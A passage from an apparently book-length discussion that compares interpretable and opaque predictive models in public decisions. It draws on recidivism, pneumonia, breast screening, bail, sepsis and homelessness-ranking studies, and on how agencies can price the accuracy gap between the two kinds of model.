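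2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict rearrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict rearrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no rearrest.

It looks like a rule of thumb, but a computer program called CORELS derived it from data. The program searches for the list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

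The analyst sets λ, the penalty for each extra rule. At 0.005, a rule is worth adding only if it corrects more than about 31 of the 6,217 training cases. There are too many possible lists to try them all, so for each unfinished list the program calculates the lowest total of error and penalties that any completed version could reach. It discards the unfinished list and all its completions if a finished list already has a lower total. The program can therefore prove that no other list built from the same conditions has a lower total on the training data, but this proof does not extend to new cases.

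The data were 6,907 records from Broward County, Florida. In ten rounds of testing on cases not used for training, the rule lists were right 66.5% of the time on average. COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time, counting a medium or high score as a prediction of rearrest. This difference is much smaller than the variation between rounds. Since 46% of the people were rearrested, predicting that nobody would be rearrested would have been right 54% of the time. Both models are wrong for about one person in three, so their equal accuracy is not a good reason to use either.

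The comparison has two weaknesses as evidence about whether complexity was needed. First, the lists were trained on cases from the same county and years as the test cases, which gave them an advantage over an existing commercial product. Second, COMPAS is opaque mainly because it is secret, and Rudin herself thinks it would be interpretable if its owner published it. Angelino and colleagues also report that their lists were about as accurate as methods such as random forests, which is better evidence that complexity was unnecessary.

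A readable model can still be unfair. Both the lists and COMPAS produced more false positives among Black defendants than among white defendants, even though the lists don't use race. On average, Black defendants in the data were younger and had more past crimes (4.4 compared with 2.6). Anyone can see from the list how age and criminal record lead to this result, and can ask whether the number of past charges reflects a person's conduct or where police patrol. Angelino and colleagues do not recommend using the list in court. They warn that such models can't guide policy by themselves because they are not causal and don't account for the consequences of errors.

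### Asthma and pneumonia

The asthma example that Wang and colleagues recount did the most to persuade people of the value of readable models. It began in the mid-1990s, when American researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network, an opaque model built from layers of adjustable weights, had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

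A separate model made of readable rules, trained on the same records, included one that said patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. But doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and the rule reflected the intensive care these patients had received. A hospital that used the forecast to send asthma patients home would have deprived them of that care.

The researchers decided not to use the neural network, despite its accuracy. They could have corrected it for asthma, but they feared that it had learned other dangerous patterns that no readable rule had revealed.

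Rich Caruana and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to the problem with records of 14,199 patients. They used a generalised additive model, which gives each recorded fact its own curve and adds up the values, along with a few terms for pairs of facts. A doctor can look at the curve for age, or the points for asthma, and delete or redraw any part that makes no medical sense. The model had an AUC of 0.858, slightly better than logistic regression at 0.843 and a random forest at 0.846. So a readable model achieved the accuracy that had seemed to require a neural network twenty years earlier.

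The new model also learned that asthma lowers risk, so readability alone did not correct the mistake. Someone who knew how hospitals treat asthma had to notice the term and recognise the cause. A false pattern that sounds plausible might pass the same inspection. The housing office's points table would show a low score for recent job loss, but only a caseworker who knew how often the office had paid those tenants' rent would see anything wrong with it.

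### Accuracy on public records

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, tested the claim that interpretable models are as accurate as opaque ones on two public-sector problems. One was to find Portuguese pupils at risk of failing their final year, so that a school could give them extra teaching. The other was to find high-priced houses in King County, Washington, so that tax assessors could inspect them. For both problems, the researchers assumed that staff could deal with only a quarter of the cases.

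In both problems the best opaque model had an overall accuracy of 89% and the best readable one 88%. The models also did equally well among the quarter of pupils with the highest scores. Among houses, however, 85% of the opaque model's top quarter were high-priced, compared with 78% for the best readable model. If assessors visited the top quarter of the 21,613 houses, the opaque model would lead them to about 380 more high-priced houses than the readable one. An agency that compared only overall accuracy would have missed this difference. The school data also had some leakage, because the counts of absences and past failures included the year being predicted. Bell and colleagues consider this harmless to the comparison because it helped every model, but an easier task can also hide a difference between models.

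Sometimes an opaque model predicts only slightly better than an interpretable one. Nielsen, Raaschou-Pedersen and colleagues (2024), in *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy*, used school grades to forecast which Danish students would complete their degrees. A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, had an AUC of 0.696, compared with 0.685 for logistic regression. An older kind of neural network did worse than both, at 0.674. Using only the grade average and the chosen programme gave 0.646, so most of the improvement came from using the full grades with any of the three models.

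These studies predate the current tabular foundation models, which their developers train in advance on huge numbers of mostly artificial tables. An agency then supplies its past cases and its new ones together, and the model returns forecasts without further training. *TabPFN-3* (2026), a report on one such model by its developers, claims that these models have overtaken boosted trees, the previous leaders, on standard tests with small and medium-sized datasets. Boosted trees are long sequences of decision trees in which each tree corrects the errors of those before it.

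*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) reports an outside test of 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults. TabPFN-3 had the highest average AUC, at 0.764, against 0.750 for the best boosted trees. A separate experiment on six of the datasets removed defaults to test how the methods handled rare outcomes. Logistic regression was well behind when 15% of borrowers defaulted, but the gap was smaller when defaults were very rare.

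| Task | Measure | Readable model | Opaque model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrest in Broward County | Accuracy | 66.5% (rule lists) | 66.0% (COMPAS) |
| Death from pneumonia | AUC | 0.858 (additive model) | 0.849 (boosted trees) |
| Pupils who fail | Correct in top quarter | 77% (logistic regression) | 77% (boosted trees) |
| High-priced houses | Correct in top quarter | 78% (decision tree) | 85% (boosted trees) |
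| Danish students who finish | AUC | 0.685 (logistic regression) | 0.696 (transformer) |
| Loan default, 15% default | AUC | 0.716 (logistic regression) | 0.783 (TabPFN-3) |
| Loan default, 0.25% default | AUC | 0.689 (logistic regression) | 0.718 (TabPFN-3) |

The loan results are the strongest evidence here against assuming that a readable model will do as well as an opaque one. But plain logistic regression may not be the best readable model. The additive model beat it on the pneumonia data, and Baesens and colleagues cite several credit models designed for readability that lost little accuracy.

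TabPFN-3 was also poorly calibrated. It underestimated the default rate in all 14 datasets, by 1.4 percentage points on average, while logistic regression's average error was below 0.1 percentage points. The lender can correct this by recalibrating the scores. An agency that budgeted from the raw forecasts would set aside too little money.

Foundation models don't always score higher, either. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports average scores over 49 datasets of 0.854 for TabPFN and 0.828 for XGBoost, a common version of boosted trees. But in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), XGBoost scores higher on two large collections of intensive-care records, by 0.819 to 0.792 and by 0.792 to 0.759. Since both methods are opaque, these comparisons can help an agency choose between black boxes but don't show whether it needs one.

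### Mammograms and weather maps

A mammogram is a grid of millions of brightness values, none of which means anything alone, so a short list of rules or a points table based on single pixels would be useless. Rudin accepts that images need a different kind of interpretability. She describes networks that compare parts of a new picture with typical parts of earlier ones, such as the head of a particular species of sparrow, and says they have been about as accurate as the networks they were built from. Hospitals and weather services have nevertheless adopted opaque models, after unusually demanding tests.

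In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two kinds of breast screening. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, which is standard practice in much of Europe. In the other group, an AI system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group, and reduced the number of readings by 44%. The rate of false positives was about the same.

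Some cancers found by screening would never have caused illness, so finding more is not necessarily a benefit. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings and include tumours that the earlier screening missed. The result, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, was 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial showed, as it was designed to, that AI was not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. The difference was too small to show that AI prevented interval cancers.

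The trial tested the system and the radiologists together in the setting where hospitals would use it, and doctors confirmed the diagnoses without relying on the AI score. A score on old images is much weaker evidence. Rudin cites a neural network for chest X-rays that had learned to recognise the word "portable" on the image, which identified the type of machine and had nothing to do with the patient's lungs. The network could do well in its own hospital and fail in one that used its machines differently.

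Weather services have even more chances to test a model, because the outcome of every forecast is known within days. Google DeepMind trained its GraphCast model on weather from 1979 to 2017 and tested it on later weather. Remi Lam and colleagues (2023) reported that it was more accurate than the leading physics-based forecast on about 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put its own AI model into regular operation in February 2025, alongside its physics-based model, and the US weather agency NOAA followed with AI models in December 2025.

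The physics-based systems remain necessary because they help produce the estimate of the current weather from which AI forecasts start. They can also be more reliable in conditions that the training data don't contain, which is when public warnings matter most. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025) found that the European Centre's physics-based model forecast record-breaking heat, cold and wind better than the leading AI models, which tended to underestimate how extreme the records would be. This supports Cox's point that forecasting new conditions requires an understanding of the process.

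### Reliance without understanding

These successes support a philosophical reply to Rudin. Alex John London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, observes that doctors have long relied on treatments they could not explain. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Trials have also shown that some treatments with convincing explanations are useless or harmful. London concludes that careful tests of accuracy and benefit can justify using a system, and that insisting on an explanation may lead to deaths if it means accepting a less accurate system.

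His conditions are that regulators approve a system only for the specific task on which it was tested, and that users do not treat its associations as causes. A readable model may even encourage that mistake, as Breiman's decision tree did with the Colorado judges.

Others point out that human reasoning is opaque too. *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable* (Young, 2022) describes experiments by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues on how well people think they understand decisions about reoffending, medical scans and job interviews. Participants said they understood a human expert's process better than an algorithm's. When they had to explain the process before rating their understanding, both ratings fell, but the rating for the human expert fell further. The participants had apparently assumed that experts think as they do.

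This shows that people overestimate how well they understand experts, which weakens the case for any rule that excludes a model only because nobody can follow it. It doesn't show that models are more accurate, and Young says that clear evidence of accuracy would do more to win public trust. Human and machine opacity also have different consequences. A claimant can ask an official whether she considered a particular letter, and a court can question her under oath, although her answer may be a rationalisation. A model can't be questioned in this way, but a reviewer can run it on ten thousand cases, or change one fact and run it again, which would be impractical with an official. But if the model's reasoning is faulty, it repeats the fault in every office that uses it.

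*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) argues that people can use opaque systems responsibly if they have good judgement and a minimum knowledge of how the system works. In its main example, a system flags someone as an armed threat. A guard looks at the video and sees no weapon, and doesn't need to know why the system was wrong.

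The example works because the guard can check the claim directly, before anyone comes to harm. An inspector who opens a flagged benefit claim can do the same. A judge can't check whether a defendant will be arrested in the next two years, and if the judge jails him, nobody will find out whether he would have been arrested. The claims in London's examples can also be checked, since doctors could give aspirin to some patients and compare them with others. The case for opaque models is therefore much stronger where people can observe the outcome independently of the decision.

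### Whether readers catch mistakes

Rudin's third claim implies that people who can read a model will notice when it goes wrong. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in pre-registered experiments with 3,800 participants, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021). People estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a model that used either two or eight facts about each flat. Some participants saw the formula, and others saw only the inputs and the forecast. The forecasts were the same in either case, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

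Participants who saw the formula with two facts were better at predicting the model's forecasts. But they did not follow its good forecasts more closely, and participants who could see a model's formula were worse at noticing its large mistakes about odd flats, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspect that the displayed formula gave people too much to take in and distracted them from what was odd about the flat.

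The user study by Bell and colleagues supports the same conclusion. The researchers asked 168 people who worked in education and 168 in property to predict a model's output and name its most important input. Participants did no better with readable models than with opaque ones, and found the readable models more confusing. Those who saw a decision tree often named the top question as the most important input, even when it wasn't. Some participants misunderstood the task of naming the most important input, and most spent only about ten minutes on the whole survey, so these results don't show how a trained official would do after months with one model.

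Participants in both studies were new to the model and were judging single cases. The researchers who found the asthma rule were examining the whole model before anyone used it, and they could ask doctors about anything odd. These results are compatible. An agency has good reason to want a model that its analysts and auditors can read, but it shouldn't assume that showing caseworkers the formula will make them better at spotting errors. Automatic warnings about unusual cases may help caseworkers more, and the agency can test that with its own staff.

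### Equally accurate models, different people

The Rashomon effect, which makes simple models easier to find, also creates a fairness problem. Two models that are each correct for 80% of people can disagree about as many as 40% of them, if they make their mistakes on different people. The outcome for those people would then depend on which model was chosen, even though both are equally accurate.

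The CORELS lists show this on a small scale. In seven of the ten rounds of training, the program found a list much like the one above. In the other three, it added a rule predicting rearrest for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences. A 24-year-old man with two prior offences therefore counts as low-risk or high-risk depending on which tenth of the records the analyst left out.

Charles Marx, Flavio Calmon and Berk Ustun (2020) measured the effect for simple linear models in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*. On the Broward County data, they found a model that was 1% less accurate than the best one but gave the opposite prediction for 17% of people. For 44% of people, at least one model within 1% of the best model's accuracy disagreed with its prediction. These models were readable, so readability doesn't prevent such disagreements, though it makes it easier to see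 which rule separates two similar people.

An agency misleads a claimant if it tells her that the evidence put her in the high-risk group when an equally good model would have cleared her, because her treatment depended on an analyst's arbitrary choice. The agency can look for such people by training several models that perform almost as well as the best one and listing the cases on which they disagree. It might send those cases to an official for a fresh decision or, if it is distributing help, enter them in a lottery, as the housing office did with households whose rank depended on the analyst's choices.

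Where several models are equally accurate, the agency can also choose the one with the smallest difference in error rates between groups, which can make the system fairer without losing accuracy. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, in *Machine learning for public policy*, report that the supposed conflict between fairness and accuracy may be small in actual policy work.

Agarwal, in *Trade offs between fairness and interpretability*, proves within a formal framework that for any simple classifier, some more complex one can be both fairer and more accurate. For example, a rule that treats everyone with more than three prior offences alike ignores differences among them that may matter more for one group than for another. The proof shows that a better classifier exists, but an analyst with limited data may not find it. An agency should therefore compare error rates by group as well as overall before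 it decides that two models are equally good.

### Building both models and pricing the gap

Rudin proposes that governments forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Her weaker proposal would only require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem. An agency can adopt the weaker rule without waiting for a law.

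1. **Write down what the agency must be able to check and explain.** This includes whether an official can verify a single forecast before it harms someone, and what reasons the law requires.
2. **Build both models with equal care.** The readable one deserves a modern method, such as an additive model or an optimised rule list, and time with people who know the records.
3. **Measure the gap on later cases.** The measure should match the decision, for example the number of wrong claims among those the office has time to inspect, with separate figures for each affected group.
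4. **Find out where the gap comes from.** If the opaque model has found a real pattern, an analyst may be able to add it to the readable one. If it has found leakage, the gap will disappear.
5. **Set a price on what remains.** The agency compares the value of the extra correct decisions with the cost of checking and explaining a model that nobody can read.

Suppose the benefits office can inspect 1,000 claims a year, and 700 claims are on both models' lists. For one year it pays for extra staff so that it can inspect every claim on either list. It finds 60 wrong claims among the 300 that only the points table chose, and 90 among the 300 that only the forest chose. The forest therefore finds 30 more, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10 to 50. If finding a wrong claim saves $500, the forest is worth about $15,000 a year more than the points table, and possibly as little as $5,000.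 An outside audit of the forest could easily cost more than that, in which case the office would do better with the points table.

With a hundred times as many claims and the same proportions, the forest would save about $1.5 million a year, while the audit might cost little more than before. Opacity is also less of a problem here, because any decision to cut a payment rests on what the inspector finds in the file. The claimant can contest that evidence without knowing why the forest picked her claim.

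The case for an interpretable model is stronger in pretrial detention than in breast screening. In detention, the forecast is part of the reason for the decision, and nobody can verify it by checking a file. An error can deprive a defendant of liberty, a harm with no agreed monetary value, and the interpretable model in Broward County was as accurate as the commercial one. In breast screening, a points table cannot be used to interpret a mammogram. AI-supported screening in the MASAI trial found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women than standard screening, and doctors could confirm each one.

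The agency can make these comparisons only if it has the product's forecast for each case. A vendor's summary of accuracy on other customers' data won't show how the product compares with a short rule list on the agency's own records. The contract should therefore give the agency the product's forecast for every case in a set of past cases with known outcomes, and permission to publish how an interpretable model did on the same cases.

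## Comparing the model with the people it would assist or replace

A vendor's model may predict better than a short list of rules but worse than the officials who make the decision now, or the officials may do worse than both. A benefits office can find out only by testing all three on the same claims.

### Three lists of 500 claims

Suppose the office inspects 5,000 randomly chosen claims, and 250 turn out to be wrong. Before anyone sees the results, officials read the files and list the 500 claims they would normally inspect. An analyst makes a second list using a rule that prioritises claimants who work irregular hours and have recently moved house. The vendor's model produces a third list.

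| Method of choosing | Wrong claims among the 500 | Correct claims among the 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 25 | 475 |
| Officials | 80 | 420 |
| Two-fact rule | 110 | 390 |
| Model | 120 | 380 |

The model finds only ten more wrong claims than the rule and only 50% more than the officials, though the vendor could truthfully advertise that it finds almost five times as many as a random draw.

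Suppose finding a wrong claim saves $500 and inspecting a correct one costs $100. All the lists are the same length, so each extra wrong claim on a list replaces a correct one and is worth $600. The model's list is worth $24,000 more than the officials', and the rule's list is worth $18,000 more. If the model costs $10,000 to run on these claims and the rule costs nothing, the office does better with the rule.

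The answer depends on what the office counts as a cost. If it includes the harm to the claimant and so puts a needless inspection at $1,000 instead of $100, each exchange is worth $1,500. The model's lead over the rule is then worth $15,000, so the model is the better choice.

The test is fair only if all three methods use what the office knew on the day of the choice. If officials normally telephone claimants before they decide, they should also do so in the test, because the call is part of present practice. Comparing the model's results this year with the officials' results last year would be unfair, because the claims may have changed.

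### Clinical and statistical prediction

Psychologists have compared two ways of making predictions for almost a century. In clinical prediction, a person weighs the facts of a case in their head. In statistical or mechanical prediction, a fixed rule, which can be as simple as a count, combines the facts.

In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess predicted how prisoners in Illinois would do on parole by taking 21 facts about each man, such as age and number of earlier offences, and counting how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. Grove and Meehl report in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that the psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed but much worse at predicting who would fail. The psychiatrists also left many cases undecided,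 while the count gave a prediction for everyone.

Paul Meehl collected about 20 such comparisons in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) and found that the rule almost always did at least as well as the person. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. It was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the clinicians were substantially better in 6% to 16%. Meehl put the clinicians' share at no more than 5% in a 1996 preface quoted in Rufus Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*.

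Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) reached a similar result for mental health practitioners, using 67 studies from 56 years of research. In their most rigorous set of 48 comparisons, statistical methods were 13% more accurate than practitioners, or roughly 53 correct predictions in a hundred compared with 47. The size of the advantage varied with the type of prediction, the setting and the amount of information available.

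These are modest averages, and many of the studies ended in a near tie. A tie may still favour the rule, because applying it takes seconds. But most of the studies concern psychology and medicine, and they count correct predictions without weighting errors by the harm they do. An agency can't assume that its own officials would lose by the same margin.

People do worse partly because they are inconsistent. An official may judge the same file differently on different days, whereas a rule always gives it the same score. Lewis Goldberg (1970) fitted a formula to the diagnoses of each of 29 clinicians. The formulas were generally more accurate than the clinicians they were based on, although they contained no knowledge the clinicians lacked.

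Meehl himself described the best case for departing from a rule. A formula might forecast that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, as he does most weeks, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore it. *In defense of clinical judgment … and mechanical prediction* (Dana and Thomas, 2006) accepts that clinicians supply information missing from the tables, but argues that a fixed rule should combine it with the rest. In the housing office, caseworkers learn over the telephone whether a tenant has savings. They could record the answer as a new field and use the points table to determine how much it counts.

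### When expert intuition deserves trust

Some experts make excellent judgements that they can't explain. Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who sensed that a floor was about to collapse, while Daniel Kahneman had spent his career on errors of judgement. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The surroundings must be regular enough for visible signs to predict what happens next, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

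Nurses in neonatal intensive care can meet both conditions. Some recognise an infection before the blood test confirms it, and they learn within a day or two whether they were right. People who pick individual shares fail the first condition, because prices already reflect most of what they can see. Experts' confidence is a poor guide, because people can feel just as sure in irregular surroundings.

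Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of a physician who had a reputation for spotting typhoid before its symptoms appeared. He examined patients by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, and so infected the people whose illness he predicted.

A caseworker in the housing office gets little usable feedback. If a household she turned down becomes homeless, she may hear about it only if the household comes back. When a household she helped keeps its home, she can't tell whether it would have done so without the payment. She may also never learn whether she was right about who was lying on the telephone, unless someone later checks the story. A restaurant inspector, by contrast, soon finds out whether a kitchen that looked dirty from the door was dirty inside. But the same inspector may be unable to predict which restaurant will cause food poisoning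 next year, so an agency has to judge expertise task by task.

An office can test its officials' predictions with little effort by asking them to write down a percentage chance for each case before the outcome is known. After a few hundred cases, the office can calculate the officials' calibration and ranking accuracy as it would for a model.

Irregular surroundings limit both people and models, but a model can detect a weak pattern across thousands of cases and apply it consistently, which people find hard.

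### Bail and selective labels

Judges who decide on bail also lack good feedback. A judge who jails a defendant never learns whether the defendant would have come back to court. Court records contain outcomes only for the defendants whom judges released, which makes it difficult to compare judges with a model. This is the selective labels problem. It differs from decision dependency, in which the office's help changes what happens to a household, because jailing a defendant prevents anyone from observing the outcome.

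Suppose a model would release a man whom the judge jailed. Among released defendants with the same age and record, 10% missed their court dates, so an analyst might assign him a 10% risk. But the judge may have jailed him because he said in court that he was leaving the state, a remark nobody entered in the file. The analyst would then credit the model for releasing a man who would have missed his court date.

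Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, found a partial way round this problem in New York City, where court shift schedules assign defendants to judges more or less at random. Lenient and strict judges therefore see similar defendants on average, even in characteristics that no one records.

For example, suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each have 1,000 defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 135 miss court. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 110 miss court, so jailing 100 more people has prevented 25 missed dates. The analyst takes the lenient judge's 900 released defendants and picks out the 100 with the highest scores from the model. If 45 of them missed court, jailing those 100 would have left 800 people free and only 90 missed dates, compared with the strict judge's 110. The analyst doesn't have to guess what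 anyone in jail would have done, because the outcomes of all 900 released defendants are known.

In the New York data, using the model could reduce missed court dates as much as the stricter judges did, with roughly half as many additional defendants jailed. The judges also released many people whom the model rated as high-risk. They released 48.5% of the defendants it ranked in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear.

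The paper's best-known estimates are larger. The model would reduce missed court dates by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or reduce the number jailed by up to 41.9% with no more missed dates. Unlike the comparison between judges, the simulation behind these figures needs outcomes for jailed defendants, which the researchers estimated from similar people whom judges had released. The comparison between judges can test only policies stricter than the most lenient judge's. It therefore supports the claim that a model could choose better whom to jail, but gives less direct support to the claim that a city could release two-fifths of its pretrial prisoners.

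The estimate also assumes that judges care only about the outcome the model predicts. New York law required them to consider the risk of flight, but a judge may also want to prevent violence or keep a parent at home. The researchers found that the model could also reduce rearrests for violent crime without increasing racial disparities in jail, but they could not test every aim a judge might have. The simulation also assumes that the decision-maker follows the model's ranking in every case, whereas judges who receive a score can ignore it.

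A model trained only to imitate the judges' decisions also did better than the people it imitated, as Goldberg's formulas had. Much of the gain may therefore come from consistency, which a much simpler rule would also provide. Jongbin Jung and colleagues tested a bail checklist based on a defendant's age and number of earlier missed court dates in *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions* (2017). After allowing for the missing outcomes, they estimated that the checklist did significantly better than judges and about as well as a random forest that used every available fact.

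### Predicting the lives of 4,242 families

The largest direct test of complex against simple models in social prediction was the Fragile Families Challenge. Researchers had followed 4,242 American families from a child's birth and had data on almost 13,000 variables up to the child's ninth year. They asked outsiders to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, the household's material hardship and whether the household had been evicted. They gave the outsiders the outcomes for half of the families and scored the predictions on families whose outcomes were held back until the end.

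*Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (Matthew Salganik and colleagues, 2020) reports results from 160 teams. Their models were scored by R², the proportion by which a model reduces squared error compared with predicting the average for everyone. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. They were only slightly better than a regression with four inputs: the mother's race, education and marital status, and a related measure from when the child was nine. The error depended far more on which family a team was predicting than on which method it used.

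This is strong evidence that more facts and more complex methods may add little to a forecast of someone's life six years ahead. Such forecasts may still be useful for choosing whom to help. Suppose 6% of all tenants will lose their homes, and a model places a tenth of all tenants in a high-risk group. In that group 20% will lose their homes, compared with 4.4% of the other tenants. The model's R² is only about 0.04, yet the group includes a third of all the tenants who will lose their homes.

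The results from Allegheny County are more encouraging. The county wanted to give rental assistance to the tenants most likely to become homeless, but its existing process used rules such as first come, first served. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes models trained on records from 2012 to 2023 that predict whether a tenant will need homelessness services in the next 12 months. The models identified 28% of the people who became homeless and whom the existing process had overlooked. They also performed ten times better than random selection and at least 20% better than simpler baselines.

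If those two figures use the same measure, the best baseline was itself about eight times better than random selection. Most of the gain came from predicting risk at all, which the queue had never done. The county then ran the models in shadow mode, scoring new cases without anyone acting on the scores. This guards against leakage, because the records can't contain anything about the outcome when a case is scored.

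### COMPAS and 400 lay people

*The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018) compared COMPAS with people who had no legal training. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid recruited 400 workers online and gave each 50 short descriptions of defendants from Broward County, listing age, sex, the current charge and the criminal record. The workers predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. Across 1,000 defendants, the majority vote of 20 workers was right 67.0% of the time and COMPAS 65.2%. A single worker averaged about 62%.

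The gap between the vote and COMPAS is small enough to be chance in a sample of 1,000 cases. Dressel and Farid also fitted a formula that used only age and number of prior convictions, and it was right 66.8% of the time. The readable rule list for the same county does about as well. A court that bought COMPAS therefore gained no accuracy on these cases over a formula using two facts from the file.

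The experiment is weaker evidence of how well people would do in a courtroom. Workers learned after every answer whether they had been right, and nearly half of the defendants did reoffend, so the conditions were close to the regular environment and quick feedback that Kahneman and Klein describe. Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues (2020), in *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism*, repeated the experiment under the same conditions and obtained almost the same result. On three other sets of cases, however, the statistical models beat the people. The gap was widest when participants received no feedback, as is normal for judges. The models also did better than people when both had more facts about each case, because people made poorer use of the extra information.

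### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early antibiotics can save the patient. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record systems, offered its customers a model to warn of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals used the model before outside researchers published a thorough test.

Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. This was an external validation, because the model was built elsewhere. It missed 67% of patients with sepsis, although it produced alerts for 18% of all patients. Its AUC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

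For every 1,000 hospital stays, about 66 patients had sepsis. The model produced alerts for roughly 180 patients, 22 of whom had sepsis. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to most of those 22, so the alerts identified only about five patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated in time. Comparing the model with current practice reduces its apparent usefulness far more than its low AUC does.

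In 2024, Fahad Kamran and colleagues examined when the model raised its scores and found part of the reason. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders tests and drugs, and those orders can enter the model's inputs, so the scores partly reflected suspicions doctors already had. Over a patient's whole stay, the AUC was 0.87. It fell to 0.62 when they used only the scores from before patients met the definition of sepsis, and was close to 0.5, no better than chance, when they used only those from before doctors had begun to act on a suspicion.

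Epic revised the model. STAT, a health news outlet, reported in 2022 that the new version used a different definition of when sepsis begins and that Epic advised hospitals to train it on their own patients. These changes address two weaknesses of the original, but they also make one hospital's results with the new version less useful for predicting another's.

A weak forecast can still be part of a useful service. Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned about 600 patients in a Cleveland emergency department to care with or without Epic's early warnings, which went to doctors and pharmacists. Patients in the warning group received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours in the other group. A pharmacist who watches for alerts and prepares the drug may have contributed as much as the model.

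Other sepsis systems have better records. Liu and colleagues cite one that increased treatment and another whose introduction coincided with fewer deaths. The second result comes from comparing deaths before and after the system was introduced, so other changes in the hospital could account for some of the drop.

### Language models as judges of need

An agency with no model of its own can now describe two applicants to a language model and ask which needs help more. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025), in *Street-Level AI*, tested this with questionnaires from 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people seeking homelessness services in St. Louis. For privacy, the researchers ran two small models on their own computers, one from Meta's Llama family and one from DeepSeek. The models compared households in pairs, and a program combined their choices into a ranking.

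The researchers ran the procedure twice with each model. The correlation between each model's two rankings ranged from 0.03 to 0.48, where 1 would mean the same order both times. Some of this instability probably came from the procedure, which compared only a random 40% of the pairs. The facts that influenced the rankings also changed between runs, and sometimes a question the applicant had left unanswered carried considerable weight.

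The models' rankings had almost no relation to the official vulnerability scores. That alone doesn't prove the rankings wrong, because the main official score is a weak predictor and critics have found racial bias in it. Pokharel and colleagues also checked which ranking best predicted who had received intensive housing support. For single adults, the main official score had an AUC of 0.69, compared with 0.62 for the Llama model and about 0.52 for the DeepSeek model. For families and young people, every ranking was close to chance. Housing depends on what is vacant that week, so this test measures agreement with past allocations more than it measures need.

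In another part of the study, eight larger models, including GPT-4, chose which of two households should get long-term housing. When the models saw only each household's risk of becoming homeless again, seven consistently favoured the household with the lower risk, while GPT-3.5 favoured the one with the higher risk. A city that switched models could therefore reverse its policy without anyone deciding to.

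The same team proposed two checks in a later paper. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, count circular triads, in which a model prefers household A to B, B to C and C to A. If r is the share of all sets of three that are circular, then for a large group the coefficient of consistency is approximately

ζ = 1 − 4r

A judge who tossed a coin for every pair would produce circles in a quarter of the sets and have a ζ of about 0. If one set in twenty is circular, ζ is 0.8. The second check is to repeat the whole ranking and measure how closely the two results agree.

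A model can do well on one check and badly on the other. Among three small models, Llama had the fewest circles in its choices on all four data sets, which included emergency patients as well as homeless households. Qwen's rankings agreed best from run to run on all four, but it had the most circles on three of them. Comparing more pairs makes the final ranking steadier but doesn't make the individual choices more coherent. A model can also pass both checks while being biased in the same way every time.

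These small models are much weaker than current ones, so their scores soon become out of date. In newer tests, language models mostly predict an outcome. *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (2026) tested frontier models on the records of cancer patients, without training them further. Their estimates of survival time were realistic, but the models ranked patients by risk less accurately than a forest model trained for the task, for every type of cancer and in both groups of patients. The paper suggests that they are most useful where nobody can train a specialised model.

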